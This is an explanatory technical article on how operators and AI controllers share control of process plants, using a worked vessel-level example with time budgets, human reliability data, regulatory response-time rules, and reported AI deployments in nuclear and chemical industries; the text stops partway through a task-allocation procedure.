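# Operators and AI controllers running the same plant: dividing decisions, response times and safety

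## Who controls a process plant, and where AI now takes part

A process plant makes its product by passing liquids, gases and heat through fixed equipment such as vessels, columns, furnaces and reactors. Oil refineries and chemical plants are process plants, and power stations work in much the same way. For decades automatic equipment has made most of the second-by-second adjustments. The operators, a small crew in a control room, monitor the plant, change its targets and other settings, and step in when something goes wrong.

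Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) systems to their plants. Some search documents for the staff or recommend actions to the operator, and a few operate equipment themselves. In those few cases, a person and a machine may both be able to move the same valve at the same moment for different reasons. Older automation also raised this problem, but only mildly.

### Holding a level steady

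The basic unit of control is the feedback loop. A sensor measures a quantity, and a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value for that quantity. The controller then moves a valve to reduce the difference. The sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats, often once a second or faster.

Take an assumed example, an upright vessel with a cross-section of 4 square metres. Liquid arrives at a rate that depends on the unit upstream and leaves through a single outlet valve. The normal level, which is also the setpoint, is 1.0 m. Writing h for the level in metres, and q_in and q_out for the flows in and out, the balance is

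4 × dh/dt = q_in − q_out

so the level rises at a speed equal to the surplus inflow divided by the area. One cubic metre of surplus liquid lifts it by 0.25 m. As long as the outflow depends on the valve and hardly at all on the level, nothing in the vessel itself brings the level back. Even a small surplus will fill it eventually.

Most loops in a plant use proportional-integral (PI) control. For this vessel the rule is

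valve opening = u₀ + K × [ e + (1/T) × ∫ e dt ]

where e is the level minus the setpoint, u₀ is the starting position of the valve, and K and T are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose K is 50 percentage points of valve travel per metre and T is 10 minutes. If the level stands 0.1 m too high, the proportional part opens the valve by 5 points at once. The integral part adds another 5 points for every ten minutes that the error lasts.

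The integral part removes the lasting error that the proportional part leaves when the load changes. Suppose the upstream unit permanently sends more liquid, and the outlet valve has to open 10 points wider to pass it. A purely proportional controller holds the valve 10 points wider only while the level is 0.2 m above the setpoint, so the level settles at 1.2 m. The integral part keeps growing until the error is gone and the level is back at 1.0 m. In exchange, the valve position now depends on past errors as well as the present one.

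An operator can intervene in such a loop either by leaving it in automatic and changing the setpoint, or by switching it to manual and setting the valve opening directly. In manual, the controller no longer moves the valve.

Model predictive control sits above these loops in many large plants. A PI controller reacts to an error that already exists, whereas a predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to work out where the plant is going. At each step it takes the latest measurements, calculates the future path of the level for many possible sequences of valve moves, and picks the sequence with the lowest cost. A typical cost for the vessel would be

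J = Σ (h_k − 1.0)² + λ × Σ (Δu_k)²

where h_k is the predicted level at step k, Δu_k is the change in valve opening at that step, and the calculation rejects any sequence that breaks a stated limit, such as a level above 1.4 m. The controller carries out only the first move, throws the rest of the plan away, and repeats the whole calculation with new measurements a moment later. The number λ is the price of moving the valve. A high price lets the level wander so that the unit downstream gets a smooth flow, and a low price holds the level tightly and passes every disturbance on.

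A predictive controller usually writes setpoints to the PI loops below it, and those loops move the valves. The controller's predictions are only as accurate as its model. If the outlet valve has jammed and the model still assumes that it moves, the controller will keep making plans that depend on that valve, and new measurements will only partly correct them.

### The alarm and the trip

The vessel has a high-level alarm at 1.4 m, by which point 1.6 cubic metres of surplus liquid have collected. The alarm does not act on the process, so the operator has to notice it, work out the cause and respond, for instance by opening the outlet valve by hand or asking for less flow from the upstream unit.

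At 2.0 m an independent trip closes a separate shut-off valve on the inlet. The trip is part of the safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts the process down when a dangerous limit is reached. It has its own sensor, logic and valve to guard against faults in the ordinary ones. If the ordinary level sensor sticks at 1.0 m, for example, only a second sensor can detect the rising liquid. The PI loop calculates no error and does not move its valve, an alarm on the same sensor stays silent, and the operator's screen shows a normal level.

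| Level | Surplus liquid above normal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | none | The loop holds the level at its setpoint |
| 1.4 m | 1.6 m³ | The alarm sounds and the operator has to respond |
| 2.0 m | 4.0 m³ | The independent trip closes the inlet |

After the alarm, the operator has 2.4 cubic metres in which to act before the trip. The operator and any AI controller on this vessel move the same outlet valve, but neither can move the trip's valve.

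### Who makes the decisions

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, counted three parties in the control room: the operator, the automatic system and the designer, whose decisions are built into the automatic system and the operators' training. The designer cannot foresee every disturbance, so the plant needs a competent person on site to act for the designer and, on this view, complete the design by handling unforeseen faults.

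The same paper breaks a decision into steps that apply to a person or a computer: observe, identify the state of the plant, interpret what it implies, rank the goals, plan and act. Experienced people skip most of these steps by recognising a pattern and going straight to a response, which is quick and usually right but fails when a situation only looks familiar. Designers can take over some of the steps, and Rasmussen and Goodstein noticed that even the wording of a message shifts authority. A display can present a neutral fact, advice, a recommendation, an instruction or an order, and each assigns responsibility for the outcome slightly differently.

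They accepted that people cannot be in the loop for the fastest and most serious events, and that the designer should automate the protection. The trip can then protect the vessel at 2.0 m while the operator keeps production going below that, and the two can work independently. But they added that such a clean division is uncommon, because most designers do not fully trust their own automatic protection and instruct operators to check that it has worked and to step in if it has not. An operator with that job has to know why the protection exists and when overriding it would be a mistake. In their experience, plants gave operators plenty of information about how equipment works but very little about the reasons behind it, which were hard to recover later and sometimes survived only in old minutes of project meetings.

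They proposed giving operators the designers' own models to work with, instead of trying to script every response in advance. That advice is harder to follow when the controller has learned its behaviour from data, because for many of its outputs no designer ever had a reason that could have gone into a manual.

### Advising and acting

An advisory controller is a computer system that recommends diagnoses or actions but cannot act on the plant. A semi-autonomous controller acts on the plant by itself within limits people have set. On the example vessel, an advisory controller might recommend opening the outlet valve from 50 to 60 per cent, but the level would keep rising until the operator made the change. A semi-autonomous controller would open the valve itself, within a range engineers had set beforehand.

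Taken literally, the second definition includes an ordinary PI loop, although a PI loop only follows the setpoint it is given. Predictive control chooses setpoints, and an AI system may also diagnose a fault and choose the response. Some arrangements fall between pure advice and fully independent action, such as a system that acts unless the operator objects in time. Researchers rank these arrangements as levels of automation.

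The vendor's name for a product is a poor guide to how much control the software has in a particular installation. Anyone assessing the installation needs to check whether the software's output can reach a valve or setpoint without a person in between. An "adviser" with permission to write to the control system can become semi-autonomous through a single configuration change.

Parallel operation means that the operator and controller observe, decide about or act on the same process at the same time. This includes the advisory case, where both assess the plant but only the operator can act on it. With a semi-autonomous controller, both can also operate the equipment. Suppose the level in the vessel is 1.3 m and rising. The controller opens the outlet valve to lower it, but the operator, who has just heard by phone that the tank downstream is nearly full, closes it. Each action is reasonable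 given the information it was based on, but the level keeps rising towards the alarm.

### Searching documents: the US reactor fleet

The widest recent rollout of AI in the American power industry is also the furthest removed from plant control. Companies have offered AI to nearly all 94 US reactors this year, and most have accepted, according to IEEE Spectrum reporting quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). In such reports, "operations" means running the business. The two main products search records and help with paperwork, and according to the same reporting they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

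One of them is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported its fleet-wide launch in August. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) helped develop it. Slides from EPRI list Constellation, PG&E and Southern among the utilities on its oversight committee.

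According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, NIVA has two assistants so far. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides, standards and technical reports. The other searches by meaning as well as keyword to find past operating experience that resembles a present problem. NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Atomic Canyon says it trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission data, and that answers cite their sources so staff can check them.

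So NIVA searches documents and is not yet an advisory controller, though that may change soon. Nuclear Engineering International describes a troubleshooting assistant, with a restricted pilot planned for late 2026, that would give diagnostic advice by suggesting likely failure points in equipment and taking staff through a problem step by step. EPRI (2026) already lists "decision support" among the project's aims. The planned citations would let an engineer confirm that a manual contains a given statement, but the engineer would still have to judge whether the statement applies to a particular pump in its current condition.

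Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of the vendor Atomic Canyon, does not expect AI to make decisions about running nuclear plants in either the short or the long term, because of regulation and risk (IT之家, *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI*, 2026). He is forecasting a market his company sells to. In research, engineers at Purdue University have gone further by adjusting a reactor's power remotely and automatically (Patel, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, 2026).

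Plant owners have reported few results. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors and took part in six months of pilots, told World Nuclear News only that it is "exploring" how such tools can help its employees find and apply expertise. Nuclear Engineering International repeats a stronger claim, that field testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no error rate. Martin and Tylecote (2026), in *AI in nuclear operations*, a sponsored article, call the results across nuclear utilities mixed. The consultancy ScottMadden finds the strongest evidence of lasting value in a different kind of AI, physics-constrained models that help design the reactor core and plan its fuel. These engineering tools are not used to control reactors. Utilities have used them across whole fleets for several operating cycles, with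 published fuel savings.

### Advising: Evonik Oxeno

COMPAS, a system at the German chemical company Evonik Oxeno, is much closer to the process and is a clear case of an advisory controller. The company already uses it at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. Evonik described it in its own magazine on 16 November 2026, in the article *When the Plant Thinks Ahead*.

The engineers built a conventional simulation from physics and measured material data, and checked it against real operating data. Such a simulation can take hours to find a good way of running the plant, which is too slow for an operator. So they ran it in advance for more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. They call this a grey-box model because it combines known physics with patterns learned from data. In service, it uses current process data to recommend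 an efficient way to run the plant within seconds. The recommendation appears on a dashboard, and the operator decides whether to follow it.

A plant's history covers only a fraction of the states it could be in, and training on simulations can fill in the rest. But nobody can check a simulation against operating data for states the plant has never been in, so the advice there depends on the simulated physics being correct.

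The best-documented use is in making 1-butene, which the plant has to separate from a mixture of very similar molecules, a process that takes a lot of energy. Such plants often purify the product more than the specification requires so that it never falls short. COMPAS helps operators use less steam while still meeting the specification. Evonik reports that steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6 per cent and CO₂ emissions by more than 8.8 per cent in the first applications. The project team hopes for savings of 9 to 18 per cent in the long run.

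Those first two figures are the best owner's results among the three deployments, because a company that runs the plant reports a measured change. However, Evonik Oxeno also developed the software, so it is not a disinterested source. The saving comes from reducing a margin, so the plant now runs nearer to a limit than it used to. Here the limit is on product quality, and crossing it would mean off-specification butene. Reducing the margin on a pressure or a level in the same way would use up room that an operator may need in a fault.

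### Acting: Honeywell at Borouge

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is, by the vendor's own description, at least partly a semi-autonomous controller. In its announcement of 9 June 2026, Honeywell (2026) says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on behalf of the operator to resolve abnormal situations. It runs within Honeywell's existing control system, and the company planned to sell it from the third quarter of 2026.

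The live trial took place at the Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, which belongs to the petrochemical producer Borouge. After trials in 2025, Borouge announced in January that it had completed a proof of concept in a working production environment. According to the announcement, which Automation.com published as *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. These figures are projections from a trial, not achieved savings. Borouge also credits the technology with better process safety, but gives no counts of alarms, trips or incidents.

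The two companies' accounts also differ in tone. Honeywell's head of process automation says the product "brings autonomous control rooms into production," while Borouge says it will next further demonstrate the technology's potential and assess whether to extend its use. Borouge's description fits a proof of concept better. Neither company identifies the valves or setpoints that the software could change at Ruwais or says whether an operator had to confirm each move, so an outsider cannot judge how much authority the software had in the trial.

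The only performance figure from Honeywell itself is that the platform predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in "multiple pilots", which may or may not include Ruwais. Many of the warnings could have been much shorter than that average. The company does not report how many predictions were false, and an operator who gets a false one every hour will soon stop checking the predictions.

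Later figures from the owner, Borouge, are targets for whole programmes and do not isolate the control-room software. The company's digital programme had a target of $575 million in value for 2025, according to the January press release on Zawya, and TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026) gives a newer target for the group. A before-and-after comparison for 2026 would also be hard to interpret, because the company had to restore the complex after Iranian attacks, as MEED's *Borouge restores Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks* (2026) reported in August.

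As part of its case for the product, Honeywell expects the software to widen each operator's area of responsibility and let less experienced people run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. This may well be true in normal operation, but when the software meets a fault it cannot handle, the plant will depend on the on-site representative that Rasmussen and Goodstein had in mind, who may by then be a newer operator with more equipment to watch.

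## How fast operators and controllers respond, and how much time the plant allows

Whether an operator can take over from a controller in trouble depends first on how much time the process allows. An engineer compares that time with the total time people and equipment need to respond, in a calculation called a time budget. If the response takes longer than the process allows, it has to be automatic, or the process itself has to change.

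### How long the plant takes to become dangerous

Process safety time is the time from the start of a fault to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, takes nearly the same definition from the international standard IEC 61508 in its glossary entry *Process Safety Time*.

A first estimate divides a distance by a speed. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, used the formula

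time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

and then checked each result with a dynamic simulation, because real temperatures and pressures seldom change at a constant rate. Their clock starts at the alarm, whereas the standard definition starts it at the fault. Two engineers can therefore quote different process safety times for the same equipment and both be right, so a time budget needs a stated starting point.

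If somebody has left the example vessel's PI loop in manual, the outlet valve stays where it is when the inflow rises above the outflow and remains there. The level then rises 3 cm a minute in a slow fault, where the surplus inflow is 0.002 cubic metres per second, and 30 cm a minute in a fast fault, where it is 0.02.

| Time from the start of the fault | Slow fault (0.002 m³/s) | Fast fault (0.02 m³/s) |
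|---|---|---|
| Level 0.05 m above the setpoint | 100 s | 10 s |
| Alarm at 1.4 m | 800 s | 80 s |
| Trip at 2.0 m | 2,000 s | 200 s |

The alarm sounds 20 minutes before the trip in the slow fault and 2 minutes before it in the fast one. A controller that detects the rise at 1.05 m, without waiting for the alarm, gains 700 s in the slow fault and 70 s in the fast one.

The trip comes before the hazardous event, which for this vessel would be liquid leaving through the top. If that happens at 2.5 m, the process safety time of the fast fault is 300 s. The level takes 200 s to reach the trip setting, which leaves the trip 100 s to stop the inflow. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a rule of thumb that a safety instrumented function (SIF), such as this trip, should respond within half the process safety time. Half of 300 s is 150 s, when the level has not yet reached the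 trip setting. The rule is useful here only if time is counted from the trip setting, which gives the trip 50 s to respond. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, uses separate names for the time before the trip setting and the time after it, which avoids the confusion.

### From noticing to effect

An operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it, choose an action, carry it out and wait for it to work. The wait is easy to leave out of a time budget. If the outlet valve needs 90 s to move and stop the rise, the operator must act within 1,910 s of the start of the slow fault, or within 110 s of the start of the fast one. In the fast fault, the alarm sounds at 80 s, which leaves 30 s to notice, diagnose, choose and act.

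Operators can miss a problem even in a quiet control room. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, describes a nuclear training scenario in which a cooling-water pump stopped while the alarm panel was dark. One of the 14 crews missed it, and the comments on that crew mention poor practices and a lack of questioning attitude. In the wider training data, most of the signals that crews missed were ones that no procedure required them to check. An advisory controller could help because it monitors every measurement continuously.

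Carrying out a known step usually takes seconds. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues timed people working through an emergency procedure on simulated reactor controls. A computer listed the steps and did some of them. Reaction times averaged 8.76 s when the automation waited for the person's consent and 7.31 s when it went ahead unless the person objected. Participants felt more time pressure in the second arrangement, possibly because they had to watch the automation and keep track of how much time they had left to stop it. Watkins and colleagues are unsure whether the results apply to more experienced operators. The task also required little diagnosis, since the procedure specified what to look for.

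Operators take minutes to respond when the time includes diagnosis. Kancev and Hausherr (2025), in *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation*, list the median times they used for 25 operator actions in the risk model of a Swiss nuclear plant. Twenty are under seven minutes, and the longest is about 111 minutes. They calculate each time by multiplying a nominal time by factors for experience, stress and interface quality. For the longest, a heavy workload raises the nominal 60 minutes by 28 per cent, and a mediocre interface raises the result by a further 44 per cent. Analysts may take nominal times from simulator tests, interviews or expert judgement, so the times in such a model are not necessarily measurements.

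Most published measurements come from nuclear simulators. There are far fewer for process plants, mainly from small studies such as the experiments on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Process operators may also work alone, whereas the nuclear crews usually have several members who can check each other.

### How errors fall as time grows

A median response time doesn't show how much longer the slower half of crews take. In *Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) estimated how often crews fail to reach the right decision within the time available. They combined a curve from a 1983 handbook with simulator results from licensed crews, nine in Korea and 14 at the Halden laboratory in Norway.

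| Time available for diagnosis | Median estimate of failure | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9.9% | 2.8% to 27% |
| 12 minutes | 5.5% | 1.2% to 18% |
| 20 minutes | 2.3% | 0.3% to 9% |
| 25 minutes | 1.4% | 0.2% to 7% |
| 35 minutes | 0.05% | 0.002% to 1.1% |

The raw results are much less orderly. In Kim and colleagues' data, all seven crews failed one task that allowed only four minutes, but none failed another with the same limit. All nine crews failed a different task even though they had 100 minutes. To fit a single curve, the researchers first adjusted for conditions such as stress, training and teamwork. The very low estimates beyond 30 minutes stay close to the older curve, and a test with 14 crews is too small to establish a failure rate of one in 2,000 by itself. More time helps, but it helps less when a crew has settled on the wrong explanation. One crew entered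 the wrong procedure and never reached several later tasks.

The choice of curve can also change the estimated risk substantially. Kancev and Hausherr replaced the handbook's diagnosis curve with one that uses median response times and assumes, in effect, that a crew will diagnose correctly given enough time. The estimated error probability rose more than tenfold for one of the 25 actions and fell by 89 per cent for two others. With no change to the plant itself, the calculated frequency of reactor core damage fell by about a third.

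Another approach is to treat the time required as a range and ask how much of it lies beyond the time available. Chang reports that crew times generally fit a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If Tₐ is the time available and Tₘ the median time required, the chance of responding too late is

P = 1 − Φ( ln(Tₐ/Tₘ) / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures the spread between crews. The data give the spread as an error factor F, the time that 95 per cent of crews stay within divided by the median, and σ = ln F / 1.645. In the experiments F reached 6. For long tasks Chang considers 2 a reasonable bound, while short control-room tasks show a wider spread. A single average hides these differences, a weakness that *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, also describes.

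The formula covers only slowness. Chang counts the chance of a wrong decision separately and adds it.

### What regulators and plant guidelines allow

Nuclear regulators avoid relying on fast human responses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic safety systems for faults that develop within about 30 minutes, so that nobody has to act in the first half hour after the plant indicates that it needs protection. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes straight after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation.

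The rule allows operators to act early. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. A semi-autonomous controller would need the same restriction.

ONR allows exceptions where the situation is simple. A crane driver who hears an alarm can be expected to stop the crane in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already paying attention and the right action is always the same. An existing plant that relies on a faster response in a less obvious case has to show why automation is not reasonably practicable, and has to have unmistakable alarms, simple actions, feedback and regular training. For work outside the control room, international guidance quoted by ONR gives 60 minutes as an example minimum.

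The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead asks for a calculation and a test. In NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), the applicant uses the plant's behaviour to estimate the time available, and a documented sequence of tasks to estimate the time required. Different people then do a preliminary check of the estimates, and finally crews perform the actions in real time on a plant simulator. The margin between the two times has to cover the uncertainty in both. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and the applicant should use at least two methods in the preliminary check. If crews cannot respond in time, the applicant should consider automation.

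The NRC's method suits an AI installation better than a fixed allowance, because new advice or a new screen may lengthen or shorten the time required. The NRC warned that the time intervals in an industry standard might be wrong for digital control rooms, because engineers had validated them on analogue controls. A newer edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers how to calculate, validate and track time requirements.

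In process plants the usual reference for alarms is EEMUA's guideline 191. Akintoye and Harrow cite its recommended minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for the operator's response to an alarm that counts as a layer of protection. They tested three faults in a simulated design for a column that separates xylene:

- The alarm for a hot compressor outlet sounded at 80°C, and the design limit was 120°C.
- The column pressure alarm sounded at 0.9 bar above atmospheric pressure, and the limit was 5.3 bar.
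- The alarm for a low liquid level sounded at 20 per cent of the sump's volume, and vapour would break through below 5 per cent.

All three alarms left operators well under the recommended time to respond, so the researchers concluded that none could count as an effective safety layer. The pressure had far to rise before reaching its limit, but it rose too quickly with the overhead valve shut.

White, in *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, says that operators acted too late or not as planned in a disproportionate share of process safety incidents. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016) questions whether a designer can confidently assume only one failure in 100 alarms. This assumption matters when a risk calculation gives credit for the operator's response.

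The slow fault on the vessel allows 20 minutes between alarm and trip, which just meets the lower end of the process guideline but would not meet the British nuclear rule. Warning the operator at 1.05 m extends the time to almost 32 minutes. The fast fault leaves too little time to meet either standard, even with the early warning.

### How fast controllers respond

A controller also has to detect, decide and act. Its worst-case response time is roughly

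sampling interval + filtering + computing + valve movement + dead time

The sampling interval is the time between measurements. A controller that reads the level once a minute may not register a fault until almost a minute after it starts. In that time the level rises 3 cm in the slow fault and 30 cm in the fast one, so in the fast fault the level may already be well above 1.05 m when the controller detects it. Filtering smooths out noise but adds further delay. A 60-second moving average lags a steady rise by 30 s, during which the level rises another 15 cm in the fast fault.

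Dead time is the delay between moving a valve and seeing any change in the measurement. A controller that doesn't account for it will keep adding corrections before the first one shows up in the measurement, and then overshoot. For safety functions, ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, a manufacturer's manual, tells engineers to always assume the maximum response time. An AI controller's average computing time is similarly misleading, because the slow answers may come when the plant is in trouble.

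Model predictive control adds a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts at each step. The horizon has to be longer than the dead time, or the prediction will not include the effects of the controller's own moves. It also has to be long enough to show the level exceeding its limit. When the level in the vessel is at 1.05 m in the slow fault, a 10-minute prediction ends at 1.35 m, just below the 1.4 m limit, while a 15-minute prediction exceeds it. The longer prediction relies more on the assumption that the surplus will stay constant.

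Honeywell's reported warning time of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would be useful in the slow fault. In the fast one, the alarm comes only 80 s after the fault starts, so the same warning would be possible only if a sign of trouble appeared upstream first.

Different factors limit the speed of different kinds of controller. A rule-based controller follows instructions engineers wrote in advance, such as "open the valve by 10 points if the level passes 1.05 m and is still rising." It needs very little computing time, and engineers can establish the maximum before installing it.

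A predictive controller's calculation time varies and can increase when several limits conflict. Designers therefore set a deadline and provide a fallback in case the calculation overruns, such as continuing with the previous plan or returning control to the simpler loops. If the controller froze without alerting the operator, the operator would keep waiting for it to act.

Learned controllers such as Evonik's COMPAS can answer very quickly because they do most of their computing during training, but they answer just as quickly when they are wrong.

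A language model generates its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, so longer answers take longer. Suppose it generates 50 tokens per second. An answer with 1,500 tokens, including reasoning, takes 30 s, during which the level rises 1.5 cm in the slow fault and 15 cm in the fast one. Looking up a manual or requesting more plant data requires further rounds of generation, and a network connection can add unpredictable delays. These times are acceptable for diagnosing a slow fault but much too long for second-by-second control. The system should also time-stamp the data behind each answer and discard answers that arrive too late, because the plant's state has changed since the data was collected.

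### Alarm floods, sensor faults and unfamiliar states

In a serious fault, operators and controllers often lack good information or don't know how to use it, which the budget so far has not allowed for. The performance of operators and controllers also worsens in different ways.

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read them. If 40 arrive together and each takes 10 s to assess, assessing them all takes nearly seven minutes, longer than the fast fault lasts. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, list likely operator errors, including missing a critical alarm in an overload and responding late after misjudging the available time. They propose showing the operator how much time remains before the reactor trips.

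An alarm flood need not slow down controllers that read the measurements directly, because they do not have to work through the alarm list. However, a flood usually means that many measurements have left their normal range at once, and predictive or learned models may be least accurate under those conditions. A language model could sort the alarms by likely cause, but it would take longer to process a longer list, and its messages would give the operator more to read.

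Sensor faults can make a fast controller useless. If the level sensor sticks at 1.0 m, a rule that uses only that sensor never activates. A predictive controller might detect from the flow measurements that the level is rising, but many designs treat a mismatch between model and measurement as an unknown disturbance and correct the model to fit the sensor. This is sensible when the model error is small, but dangerous when the sensor is stuck. Cho and Lee warn that AI diagnosis is also sensitive to false signals from faulty instruments.

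If the sensor reads just 0.1 m low, the alarm does not sound until the true level is 1.5 m, which leaves 200 s less to respond in the slow fault and 20 s less in the fast one.

Operators can misread a faulty instrument too, but they can check the flow meters, telephone the next unit or ask a colleague to go and look at the vessel. These checks take minutes. A language model could make some of the same comparisons if its designers gave it access to the independent readings. If the operator and the controller both rely on the stuck sensor, having both adds little protection.

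Unfamiliar states are harder still. A rule-based controller does nothing if no rule applies, and may do the wrong thing if one applies by accident. A predictive controller with a physical model may cope with a new combination of flows, since the mass balance still holds, but not with a leak that the model leaves out. Cho and Lee say that AI diagnostic models may behave unpredictably outside their training data and lose accuracy when moved from a simulator to a real plant. A language model can use general engineering knowledge to suggest causes that nobody listed in advance, but it can also give a convincing explanation for the wrong one.

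People can work out a new problem from first principles, which is a good reason to keep them involved, but this is also their slowest way of reaching a decision. The shortcuts that Rasmussen and Goodstein described do not work for new problems, so the crew has to go through every step. The plant must therefore allow the most time for the faults that most need a person's judgement.

### The budget for advice on the vessel

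Suppose an advisory controller detects the rise at 1.05 m and recommends opening the outlet valve. The following times are assumptions, and a real plant would have to measure them with its own operators and equipment.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Controller works out and displays its advice | 30 s |
| Operator checks the advice against other instruments | 180 s |
| Operator approves it and enters the command | 30 s |
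| Valve moves and the level stops rising | 90 s |
| Total | 330 s |

In the slow fault, 1,900 s remain after detection. The response takes 330 s, which leaves a margin of about 26 minutes. Even if the level keeps rising at its full rate until the response ends, it reaches only about 1.22 m, and the alarm never sounds. In a nuclear application, this margin would still be short enough to trigger the closer NRC review.

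In the fast fault, only 190 s remain after detection, so the response is 140 s too slow. Faster advice would not solve the problem, because the other steps would still take 300 s even if the advice appeared instantly.

These totals use a single time for the operator, so they don't account for unusually slow responses. The operator takes an assumed median of 210 s to check and approve, and the other steps take a fixed 120 s. Chang's lognormal approach then gives the chance that the operator finishes too late.

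| Fault and starting point | Time left for the operator's part | Too late, narrow spread (F = 2) | Too late, wide spread (F = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, from detection at 1.05 m | 1,780 s | below 0.001% | 2.5% |
| Slow, from the alarm | 1,080 s | 0.005% | 6.6% |
| Fast, from detection at 1.05 m | 70 s | over 99% | 84% |

The wide spread is the more cautious assumption for such a short task. Under it, early detection cuts the chance of a late response to the slow fault by more than half, but one response in 40 is still too late. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the operator responds in time but approves bad advice.

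Early detection can produce false detections, because ordinary disturbances may also move the level by 0.05 m. Each one takes up to 210 s of the operator's attention, so ten in a shift would take up to 35 minutes. The designer can reduce false detections by waiting for a longer trend or comparing the inflow with the outflow, but a longer wait loses some of the time gained by detecting early.

The same figures give the largest surplus for which advice is still practical. At detection, the vessel has room for another 3.8 cubic metres before the trip. A response that takes 330 s can therefore handle a surplus of at most about 0.0115 cubic metres per second, and that leaves no margin. If the response starts only at the alarm, the limit falls to about 0.0073 cubic metres per second.

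For the fast fault, a semi-autonomous controller could open the valve without waiting for approval. If it needs 10 s to decide and send the command, and the effect takes the same 90 s, the level stops rising 110 s after the fault began, at about 1.55 m. The alarm still sounds before then, and the operator sees a valve moving that nobody in the control room has touched. At that point, the level would reach the trip in 90 s if the controller's action failed.

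## Dividing monitoring, diagnosis and control

In the vessel's fast fault, a controller has time to open the outlet valve but an operator has no time to approve the move, so the controller should act without approval. Designers must still decide who watches the instruments, who works out the cause, and who does these jobs in the slow fault, when both the operator and the controller have time. They call this the allocation of functions, and they have to do it task by task, because a controller that can open a valve quickly may be bad at detecting a failed sensor.

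### Four stages of a task

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a scheme that researchers still use widely. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. On the vessel, the levels might look like this:

| Stage | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
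| Acquiring | Operator reads each instrument | Controller highlights readings that are changing | Controller collects and filters all readings |
| Analysing | Operator works out the cause from trends | Controller predicts when the level will reach the trip | Controller diagnoses the cause |
| Choosing | Operator thinks of a response | Controller recommends one and the operator approves or refuses it | Controller picks the response |
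| Acting | Operator moves the valve | Operator starts the move and the controller completes it | Controller moves the valve and reports it |

The level of automation can differ from one stage to the next. Evonik's COMPAS does most of the work at the first two stages and recommends a choice, but the operator carries out every action. A simple rule that opens the valve at 1.05 m does almost no analysis, yet it selects and carries out the action without anyone's approval.

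The degree of automation combines the levels of automation at the four stages. Each stage is numbered from 0 (the operator does everything) to 3 (the machine does everything), so an arrangement can be written as a list such as (3, 2, 0, 0). One arrangement has a higher degree of automation than another if its numbers are at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. For example, (3, 2, 2, 0) has a higher degree of automation than (3, 2, 0, 0) because it adds a recommendation to the same monitoring and analysis.

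Many pairs of arrangements cannot be ranked by how automated they are. A system that diagnoses faults fully and leaves the response to the operator might be (3, 3, 0, 0), and the simple valve rule might be (1, 0, 3, 3). Neither is higher at every stage. The numbers add up to 6 and 7, but these totals cannot rank the two, since nobody has shown that one step in diagnosis equals one step in action. A claim that more automation makes failures worse therefore applies only to arrangements that can be ranked.

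### A procedure for allocating a task

The stages can be combined with the time budget in a procedure for each task:

1. Define the task so that it has one trigger and one deadline. "Control the level" is too broad. "Stop a rise caused by surplus inflow before the level reaches 2.0 m" is narrow enough.
2. For each of the four stages, list the information needed and who has it. An operator who hears by phone that the downstream tank is nearly full knows something that no sensor on the vessel can tell the controller.
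3. Rule out anyone who cannot finish in time. Use the slow end of the range of response times.
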